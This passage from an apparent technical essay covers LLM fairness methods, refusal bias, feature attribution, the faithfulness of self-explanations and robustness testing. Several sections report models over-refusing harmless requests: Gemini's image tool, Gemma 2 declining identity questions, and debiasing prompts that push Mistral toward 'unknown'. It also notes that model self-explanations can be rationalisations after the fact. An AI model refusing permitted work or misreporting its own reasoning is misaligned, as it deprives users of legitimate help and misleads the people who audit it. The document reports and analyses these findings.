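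Testing the attributes two at a time takes far fewer texts. The largest pair, race and religion, has 30 combinations, so 6,000 texts give each about 200. If the evaluator varies all six attributes evenly and independently in those texts, each combination in the other pairs gets at least as many. Testing in pairs would miss a harm that affects only, say, older Muslim women. The prompts would also sound odd, because no name can signal all six attributes, and few people mention their age, religion, race, sex, sexual orientation and disability when asking for a cover letter.

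## Why bias mitigation algorithms do not carry over

Toolkits such as AIF360 contain algorithms for reducing gaps between groups before, during or after training. Most of these algorithms need a group and a label for every example, but the cover-letter chatbot has neither.

### Before training: reweighing

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, changes how much each training example counts. Every combination of a group a and a label y gets the weight

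w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the hiring example, each group makes up half of the 200 applicants and half of all applicants are qualified, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every combination.

| Combination | Applicants | Share | Weight | Weighted count |
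|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, unqualified | 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, qualified | 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, unqualified | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of qualified people, so the group, or a proxy for it, is less useful for prediction. Bellamy and colleagues found that reweighing census income data made predictions fairer with little loss of accuracy.

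An LLM learns from documents. A news report of a trial may mention a judge, a defendant and two witnesses, and a journalist wrote it, so the protected attribute A could describe any of five people. The closest thing to a label Y is the next token, but no token is "favourable" in the way that "qualified" is. Without A and Y, the probabilities in the formula are undefined.

A developer could invent substitutes for the group and the label, such as the sex of the first person mentioned and whether the document is positive in tone. The reweighing formula would then produce weights, but each weight would apply to the whole document, including its grammar and its facts about criminal law. Balancing the tone of news reports also wouldn't necessarily make cover letters fairer. Reweighing still works if a firm fine-tunes an LLM on past job applications to answer "select" or "reject", because each example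 has a group and a label.

### During training: constraints and adversaries

Training with a fairness constraint means finding the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays below a limit. This can fail even on tabular data. Delaney and colleagues used Fairlearn's constraint method to train a decision tree on census incomes. The tree memorised the training data, so it had perfect accuracy and no gap in true positive rates on that data. On new data, its accuracy was 81% and the gap was 8.8 percentage points.

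Adversarial debiasing adds a second model, the adversary, which predicts each person's group from the main model's predictions. Training adjusts the main model to make its own predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate. In the hiring example, the adversary could predict group A for everyone selected and group B for everyone rejected. It would be right about 50 people in group A and 70 in group B, or 60% of the total. If the selection rates were equal, it could do no better than 50%.

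For the chatbot, the adversary would read whole letters. A reference letter that calls Emily "she" reveals her sex, and so does one that mentions her years at a women's college. The penalty would push the model to leave out true and relevant facts, a problem that doesn't arise with a yes-or-no prediction because it contains no such facts.

### Fair representations

A fair representation is an encoding of the data that keeps as much information as possible about each person but hides the protected attribute. AIF360 can learn one from a table before training. An LLM forms its own representations during training and uses them for every task.

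Anthis and colleagues argue that different tasks need different information. A lending decision should ignore gender, but help with an email about a workplace conflict may require the model to take gender dynamics into account. Removing every attribute that some task should ignore would leave the model with too little information to be useful. The developer would instead have to remove gender only for lending decisions, which they consider infeasible with current methods.

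Even removing one attribute is harder than it looks. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings trained on Google News. Asked to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the embeddings gave "homemaker". The researchers computed a gender direction g from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed that direction from every word w that should be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g)g.

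After debiasing, the embedding for "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". But Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing mostly hid the bias, because "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A résumé classifier using the "debiased" embeddings could still learn to prefer one cluster.

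A newer version of this idea works better on a closed task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked LLMs whether to interview job candidates. With short prompts, instructions to ignore race and gender kept gaps in interview rates near zero. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points despite the same instructions. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

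Karvonen and Marks then found directions for race and gender in the internal activations of four open models. For each direction u, they shifted every activation v to a neutral value b, halfway between the averages for the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

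The edit acts while the model is running, so a firm could turn it on for screening and off for emails. This partly answers the objection from Anthis and colleagues. However, the firm needs access to the model's internals. The experiment also covered only two racial groups and two sexes. It measured a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't show what the edit would do to a cover letter.

### After training: a threshold for each group

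The simplest post-processing method gives each group its own threshold and selects a person if

f(x) ≥ t_g,

where f(x) is the model's score for that person and t_g is the threshold for group g. Suppose the hiring model selects everyone who scores at least 0.60, which gives 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. Lowering group B's threshold to, say, 0.52 might raise its number to 50 and make the selection rates equal. Group B has only 40 qualified applicants, so at least 10 of those 50 would be unqualified.

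The method needs a score and a group for each person at the time of the decision. Delaney and colleagues note that AIF360 and Fairlearn require users to supply the group, while their own toolkit, OxonFair, can estimate it with a second classifier.

The chatbot has no score for whether an applicant gets a good letter. It computes a probability for each token, but that measures only how likely the token is to come next. A separate scorer could rate finished letters and reject the weak ones. But while moving a classifier's threshold is enough to select a rejected applicant, a rejected letter still has to be rewritten.

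### What developers do instead

Developers of generative models filter the training data, fine-tune on preferences, add instructions to the prompt and filter the output. These methods don't need a group and a label for every case, so developers can apply them to free text. But they don't directly control the gap between groups.

Data filtering resembles reweighing with only two weights, 0 and 1. A classifier or a rule sets the weight based on each document's content. Filtering can remove abuse, but it may also remove text by the groups it is supposed to protect.

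Preference fine-tuning shows the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model being trained gives an answer the probability π, and the original model gives it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The formula contains no protected attribute, so any effect on fairness depends on which pairs the developer chooses.

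In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used this method to reduce gender bias in three small LLMs, with training pairs from the BBQ stereotype test. Average accuracy on BBQ rose by 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and it improved for other attributes as well as gender. But these averages hid a decline on ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't support either answer and the model should reply "unknown". Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models. Part of Mistral's overall gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The gains may also be less general than they look, because the models were trained and tested on the same benchmark.

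In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four other methods, including instructions and direct edits to the model's weights, on ten small models. Reducing one kind of bias often increased another or made the model less coherent. A similar problem occurs in conventional machine learning. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which making a conventional model fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others in 57.5% of cases on average.

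Fine-tuning can also reduce bias in a model's answers to direct questions but not to indirect ones. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training meant to make it safe and helpful. When asked directly whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the original model gave a biased answer 49.6% of the time and the trained model 8.1%. When the models had to match "black" and "white" with such words, the share of biased answers rose from 64.1% before the training to 91.4% after it (50% would be neutral).

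The trained model seemed to represent "black" and "white" as colours, so its safety training may not have taken effect. In a smaller model, strengthening the racial meaning in the activations for these words reduced the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%. A fair representation would instead hide race. However, if the model represented the words as colours, matching "black" with "revolver" may not reflect a racial stereotype. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's biased share was only 38.5%.

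Prompt instructions are the easiest substitute, but they can make a model answer "unknown" even when the text contains the answer. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2023 on the BBQ bias benchmark. On questions whose answers were in the text, one added phrase reduced Mistral-7B's bias score from 4.7 to 3.1, where 0 is ideal. But the model answered "unknown" to 77.1% of these questions, up from 13.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 77.3% to 17.1%.

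The bias score missed this because of how it works:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1.

A model that answered "unknown" to 98 out of 100 questions and gave one stereotyped and one unstereotyped answer to the other two would get a perfect score of 0. Newer models may be less evasive, but a benchmark that uses this formula wouldn't show whether they are.

### Harm in the form of refusals

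An output filter can hide harm in a similar way. Suppose a developer filters a model's output with the scorer from the earlier invented example, which was more likely to flag harmless texts about group B. Only 80 of the 400 harmful texts about each group get through, and the harm rate among published texts falls from 4% to below 1% for both groups. But the filter also blocks 576 harmless texts about group B, compared with 96 about group A. An audit of the published texts would show only the lower harm rate. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce bias can shift harm in this way.

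Refusal rates differ between groups in real systems. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on 32,800 prompts, made by inserting the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests adapted from the WildGuardMix dataset. Among the religious groups tested, all three models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim people and least often when it was Taoists. Requests about Mexicans were refused more often than requests about Americans, Canadians or French people. The pattern for gender was less uniform, with no significant difference in GPT-4o.

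A low refusal rate harms the group mentioned in a prompt when refusing would protect that group, but a high refusal rate harms it when the request is harmless, such as one for a cover letter. A single refusal rate that mixes both kinds of request can't show which group is worse off.

Models can also refuse harmless requests, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that demographic words alone can trigger these refusals. But some groups appear more often in toxic test prompts, which inflates their raw refusal rates. With an adjustment for this, the gaps in refusal rates between groups reached 1.16% in Llama-3-8B and 2.16% in Teuken, a European model.

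Heavy refusal is also avoidable. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B declined to give a usable answer to 99.2% of one set of direct questions about identity. None of the other eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, did so for more than 0.4% of them. In the hardest version of another set, though, Claude's rate was 9.4%.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced unsuitable images for some prompts and refused others. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics had accused the company of being "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

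Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people, because Gemini's users live all over the world.

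Raghavan said that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and that the model became more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Google paused the generation of people while it worked on a new version.

Having an image generator show a range of people resembles demographic parity, since no one group should dominate the images. Variety is a reasonable goal for the prompt "a football player", which leaves the person's ethnicity open, but the setting largely determines the ethnicity of a German soldier in 1943. A hiring team makes this kind of judgement once, when it decides which applicants and which outcome to compare, whereas image generation requires it for every prompt.

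Google intended Gemini to take context into account. Raghavan wrote that requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting should get accurate results, but the tuning did not reliably make exceptions for such requests. His post doesn't explain how the tuning worked or how often it failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay in the image model, in Gemini's handling of the prompt, or in the way the two worked together.

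### Fair parts and unfair systems

Testing each part separately might not have revealed the fault either. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair. Their main definition of fairness requires people who are similar for the purpose of a task to have similar chances.

Suppose two advertisers compete for one space on a web page. One advertises a job and the other household goods, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid. A woman and a man are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. The household advertiser bids for her with probability 0.5 and for him with probability 0.1, because she is more likely to buy. The chance of seeing the job advert is then

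(1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40 for the woman, and (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72 for the man.

The job advertiser treated the two people identically, and the household advertiser had a relevant reason to treat them differently. The unfairness comes from the competition between the advertisers. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing an advertiser at random before anyone bids. If each advertiser gets the space half the time, each person sees the job advert with probability 0.4, but the space sometimes stays empty.

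Group metrics can fail in the same way. Dwork and Ilvento point out that a college place may be useless to a student without financial aid. In an extreme case, every student needs aid to attend, a college admits half of each group, and a separate office offers aid to half of each group. Each decision satisfies demographic parity, but if the aid goes to the admitted students in group A and the rejected students in group B, half of group A can attend and nobody in group B can.

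LLM products often consist of several parts, and the whole product can be biased even if each part passes a bias test. Suppose the hiring firm uses one model to summarise applications and another to select candidates from the summaries. The first tends to call women "warm" and men "leaders", but it passes a sentiment test because its summaries are equally positive for everyone. The second selects more of the candidates described as "leaders", whatever their names, so it passes a test that swaps only the names, but the two models together select more men.

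Combining models can also help. Dwork and Ilvento show that parts that look unfair on their own can make a fair system. Anthis and colleagues suggest that one LLM might eventually enforce fairness on another's output, but they warn that it could reinforce biases it fails to detect. If the firm's checker rated "warm" and "leader" as equally good descriptions, it would approve both summaries.

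## Explaining generated text with feature attribution

Suppose the hiring firm's summariser calls an applicant named Emily "warm", although her application says she led a team of twelve. Before changing anything, the firm wants to know which part of the application led to that word. With a tabular model, it could use a feature attribution method such as LIME or SHAP to find out which inputs led to an output.

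### LIME and SHAP on a credit score

To explain a loan applicant's score, LIME varies features such as her income and debt, then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. The coefficients show how much each feature matters for applications like hers.

SHAP uses the Shapley value. For feature i in a set N of n features, the value is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

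S is a set of features other than i, and v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people. The last bracket is the change in the score from adding feature i. The factorials weight these changes so that their sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

With only two features, income and years at the same address, v has four values:

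| Features with the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.45 |
| Address | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding income first raises the score by 0.15, and adding it after address raises it by 0.25, so income gets the average of the two, +0.20. Address adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so it gets +0.10. The two shares add up to 0.30, the difference between the applicant's score and the starting average.

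### Why the same calculation fails on a prompt

The calculation depends on subtracting one score from another, and there is no obvious way to subtract one summary from another.

A prompt also has no fixed features, so the auditor has to choose whether to divide it into paragraphs, sentences, words or tokens, and each choice gives a different explanation. The auditor can't replace a removed piece with values from other people's records, as they could with a table, so they have to delete the text, mask it or have another model write a replacement. Deleting a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of what remains.

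Finally, if the auditor deletes a sentence and "warm" disappears, the deletion may have caused the change, or "warm" might have disappeared on the next run anyway.

None of these problems is serious when an LLM performs a closed task on structured data. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), for example, applies SHAP to LLMs that read financial records and return a probability. SHAP can treat the columns as features and explain the probability.

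### Turning text into a number

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text. Its framework, MExGen, developed mainly at IBM Research, keeps the original output as a reference, alters the prompt, and uses a function called a scalarizer to express the effect on the output as a number.

If the LLM provides probabilities for its tokens, the scalarizer can be the average log probability of the original output:

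S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the altered prompt and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original output. Suppose an output has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 under the original prompt. The average log probability is −0.34. If deleting a sentence lowers the second probability to 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the average falls to −0.88, and the deleted sentence accounts for a drop of 0.54.

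When a model returns only text, as many commercial models do, MExGen generates a new output from each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original. It can do this by comparing embeddings of the two texts, by using BERTScore to match their tokens by meaning in context, or by using a separate model to estimate whether one text implies the other.

Log probability has the advantage of scoring the same fixed text every time, which avoids sampling randomness. The text-only scalarizers need a new output for each altered prompt, which adds randomness unless the decoding settings remove it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that scores from several existing attribution methods vary markedly with those settings.

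The choice of scalarizer can change the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared how different scalarizers ranked the parts of a prompt. The rankings from two text-only scalarizers had a correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on question answering, while those from log probability differed noticeably from all the others. Two auditors could therefore apply the same algorithm to the same summary and highlight different sentences because they chose different scalarizers.

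### Reducing the number of model calls

An exact Shapley calculation needs a value for every subset of the input. Twenty sentences have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets, and each one requires at least one call to the model. Even estimates from a sample of subsets can be slow. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard estimate for every token in ten documents took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor.

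TextGenSHAP reduced the computation time to about an hour by scoring whole documents first, then looking for important words only in the documents that mattered, and by reusing answers the model had already produced. Sampling fewer orderings of the tokens reduced the time for the larger of two models to five minutes. TextGenSHAP also handles the lack of a single score by treating each input token as a voter that helps elect an answer. This suits short factual answers, which often recur when the input changes slightly, better than text such as a cover letter, which might never be worded the same way twice.

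MExGen also works from large pieces to small ones. It scores paragraphs or sentences, splits the most important ones into phrases or words, and scores the resulting mixture again. One of its algorithms, C-LIME, uses about ten altered prompts per piece and changes no more than three pieces at once. An application of twenty sentences therefore takes about 200 calls. If the three most important sentences are each split into five phrases, the second round has 32 pieces and takes about 320 more calls. The total of about 520 is manageable for investigating a complaint about one summary, but it is a lot to run for every summary.

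### How well MExGen performs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about a supplied passage. They deleted the parts of the input that each method ranked highest and measured how far the score for the original output fell. A larger fall means the method found parts that affected the model. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for deletions of up to 20% of the input. C-LIME and L-SHAP are MExGen's versions of LIME and SHAP. Leave-one-out deletes each piece in turn, and PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's standard method for text.

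| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

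C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in all five comparisons, by nearly 40% with DistilBart but only 3% to 7% with the other two models. Simple leave-one-out deletion also beat PartitionSHAP in three of them. All three models are small or old by current standards, and the tasks suit attribution because a summary or an answer about a passage is supposed to come from the input. The experiments did not include open-ended writing.

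The researchers also showed explanations of ten summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. With C-LIME, 55% thought that BERTScore explained the summary well, against 35% for log probability. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60% and 34%. But in the deletion tests, log probability had worked best across different ways of scoring the output. People may simply find some highlighting more convincing. The practitioners also saw no significant difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, although C-LIME had done better in the tests.

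*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies Shapley-style explanations to generated code and code summaries. Participants also rated faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output. Most ratings were favourable, but participants can't see what drove the output, so their ratings mainly show whether an explanation matches their expectations.

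### Which Shapley guarantees survive randomness

SHAP's appeal rests partly on mathematical guarantees. Efficiency means that the features' shares add up to the total change in the score. Symmetry means that two features with identical effects get equal shares, and the null-player rule means that a feature with no effect gets nothing. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out which of these guarantees hold when the model's output is random.

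Efficiency fails when the model returns different scores for the same input. In the loan example, the score with income alone, 0.45, is used twice when income comes first and address second. It is added when calculating income's share and subtracted when calculating address's share, so the two uses cancel out when the shares are summed. Now suppose an LLM produces the scores and returns 0.45 for the first use but 0.55 for the second. Income still gets +0.20, but address gets only +0.05, so the shares add up to 0.05 less than the change in the score.

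Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by caching the first result for each subset and reusing it whenever that subset comes up. Averaging several draws makes the shares more stable but doesn't guarantee that they add up, because two averages of the same subset can still differ slightly. The researchers warn that caching may make the model look less random than it is. An auditor who clears the cache and starts again could get a different explanation whose shares also add up exactly.

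Methods that need less computation lack some guarantees even when they involve no randomness. The table compares four methods on an input with ten features. The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values within groups of three neighbouring features.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Values needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new draw every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
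| Shapley with caching | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" for the null-player rule is limited to what Naudot and colleagues prove, which is that a feature gets no credit if adding it never changes the observed result. When outputs are random, adding an irrelevant sentence will usually change the result a little by chance, so the sentence still gets some credit. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without the sentence are different subsets, and their outputs are drawn separately.

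Naudot and colleagues also tried the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to guess a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. As the number of symptoms varied, the cached version stayed closest to the standard Shapley calculation, and leave-one-out fluctuated most. But the standard calculation itself depended on random draws, so agreement with it is an imperfect test.

### From AI Explainability 360 to ICX360

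In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) review the first two years of IBM's toolkit of the same name, which had grown to ten explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. They describe a financial institution whose data scientists had four questions about their models. The toolkit had at least one method for each question.

IBM has since released a separate toolkit for LLMs, In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360). *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit's three methods, MExGen, CELL and Token Highlighter. These cover two of the institution's four questions.

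| Question | AI Explainability 360 | ICX360 |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most in general? | Simple rules and simplified models | No method |
| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP | MExGen, Token Highlighter |
| What small change would alter the decision? | Contrastive explanations | CELL |
| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | Selection of similar examples | No method |

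ICX360 keeps the older toolkit's basic software structure, with one template for methods that only query a model and another for methods that need access to its internals. It also keeps the idea of changing an input to see what happens, but adds new components to apply it to text. Segmenters divide a prompt into sentences, phrases or words, since it has no columns. Infillers write replacement text, and scalarizers convert the model's output into the number that feature attribution needs.

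ICX360 explains an output sentence or phrase as a whole. Wei and colleagues contrast this with the SHAP library, which scores every input token separately for each output token. With SHAP, a 400-token prompt and a 400-token generated letter would produce 160,000 scores.

CELL shows how much the meaning of an explanation can change when the output is text. It looks for a small edit to the prompt that produces a contrasting response. In one demonstration, the prompt asks for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, and the model answers "Airline". CELL changes "way" to "price", the model answers "$1,099", and the scalarizer classifies the two answers as contradictory. This shows only that a different question gets a different answer, whereas a rejected borrower who learns that a higher income would have led to approval learns something about the lender's model.

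### What an attribution can answer

An attribution estimates which parts of the prompt affected the output, as measured by a particular scalarizer. If the firm's summariser calls Emily "warm" because of a referee's remark about her kindness, an attribution could show the firm that the model gave the remark more weight than her management experience, but it wouldn't explain why.

General similarity measures are poorly suited to finding bias. If the firm deletes Emily's name from her application, the name will probably disappear from the summary too. That makes the summary less similar to the original, so the explanation marks the name as important even if the model treats every applicant alike. The firm would do better to swap the name for another and use a scalarizer that measures the quality in question, such as how strongly the summary presents her as a leader. Naudot and colleagues allow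 for this, and give the sentiment of the output as one possible score. But such a scalarizer is a scorer like those in the fairness tests, and its errors become errors in the explanation.

Attribution to the prompt also misses what the model learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested several methods on generated biographies and found that removing the sentences they ranked as important had a limited effect, because the models could write plausible text from memory. If a cover letter states that the employer was founded in 1998 and the prompt doesn't mention the date, no part of the prompt should score highly for it. Attribution scores also can't show whether a date is correct, since even one taken from the prompt may be wrong.

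When a model reasons at length before answering, part of the prompt may affect the answer only through the reasoning, which further complicates attribution. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the text the model has already generated. In deletion tests on small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this method improved on direct attribution by an average of 11% on two question-answering datasets and 16% on mathematics.

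There is also a theoretical limit on explaining a model's behaviour in full. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations so complete that a program could use them to compute the probability of any output from any input. They prove that, apart from small terms,

log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs.

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts those outputs, and their complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces them from the input. Roughly, a short explanation of a very accurate model would compress the outputs further than is possible. So if the outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, a complete explanation has to be long, probably too long for anyone to read. The bound hardly matters for a loan decision, because a yes or no takes only one bit to specify. The bound also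 doesn't rule out a short, accurate account of a single summary, which is all that MExGen is designed to provide.

### Asking the model to explain itself

The firm could also ask the LLM itself why the summary calls Emily "warm", which takes one more call instead of several hundred. The answer might include reasons that highlighted sentences can't express, but it might not describe what actually produced the word.

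*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) gives an example from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5 gave a formal account of using LIME to produce its attribution scores. The paper describes this as a rationalisation after the fact, not a faithful account of the computation.

The broadest recent test is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven tabular datasets rewritten as prompts. Five other LLMs predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The measure was

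gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanations have provided 10 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks, though any capable model's explanations would have provided most of the benefit.

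Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Sex affected the decision, but the cited principle had nothing to do with sex. An attribution method that varied the same feature could also have revealed this. The pattern did not extend to income predictions, where changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely.

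Some of the failures occur because models answer partly at random, which no explanation can predict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this randomness and not treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues did so for two models by repeating the questions. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Most of the shortfall in both models therefore had causes other than randomness.

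The way a user asks for an explanation can also affect how accurately it describes the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested whether ten open models could edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. Each model then classified its edited text to check whether the edit had worked. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the models first had to identify the reasons for their original answer, their edits matched the evidence chosen by human annotators more closely but were less likely to change the answer, which made them less accurate as explanations of the models' behavior.

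Both experiments used closed tasks, and Mayne and colleagues call the extension to free text an open problem. An observer can check a predicted yes or no exactly, but checking a predicted cover letter would require another scorer.

### Whether explanations help people

Mayne and colleagues used LLMs to make the predictions, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used people. The study started from 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven follow-up questions. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer. The explanations made both people and LLM judges more accurate. On average, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without explanations. The judges could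 decline to make a prediction, so some of their gain may have come from guessing more often.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Highlighting part of a prompt may work more like a citation, because the reader can check the passage. However, the MExGen study measured only what people thought of the highlighting.

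The firm can still treat the model's own explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the model's explanation for calling Emily "warm" is the referee's remark, the firm can generate twenty summaries of the original application and twenty with the remark deleted, then compare how many in each set use the word.

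## From robustness testing to red teaming

Attribution methods change an input to find out what the output depends on, whereas robustness tests check whether a small change to the input can make the model fail. For a classifier, this question can be stated exactly. For generative systems, developers rely mostly on red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries or careless users to find harmful or insecure behaviour.

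### Robustness within a fixed distance

A classifier C is robust at an input x, for a chosen limit ε, if

C(x + δ) = C(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

In other words, no change within the limit alters the class. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) gives the example of ε = 8/255 with p = ∞. For an image, this lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on a 0-to-255 scale, which a viewer would barely notice.

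Suppose a simple hiring model rescales experience (out of 20 years) and a test score (out of 100) to run from 0 to 1. It selects an applicant if

2 × experience + 3 × test − 3 > 0.

An applicant with 12 years and 80 points gets 2(0.6) + 3(0.8) − 3 = 0.6, so the model selects her. Lowering both inputs by δ lowers the result by 5δ, so the decision can't change until δ reaches 0.6/5 = 0.12. The model is therefore robust at this point for any ε below 0.12, which means that no combination of changes within that limit, tested or untested, can change the decision.

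The test needs a distance, a correct class, and changes small enough to preserve the input's meaning. The last requirement is already hard to meet with tabular data. In the example, a change of 0.12 corresponds to 2.4 years of experience and 12 test points, and an applicant with that much less of both may be unqualified.

Even for images, robustness to small changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. But the problem gave researchers a common way to compare defences, and for some defences they could prove that no attack within the size limit would succeed.

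### Why a prompt has no natural limit

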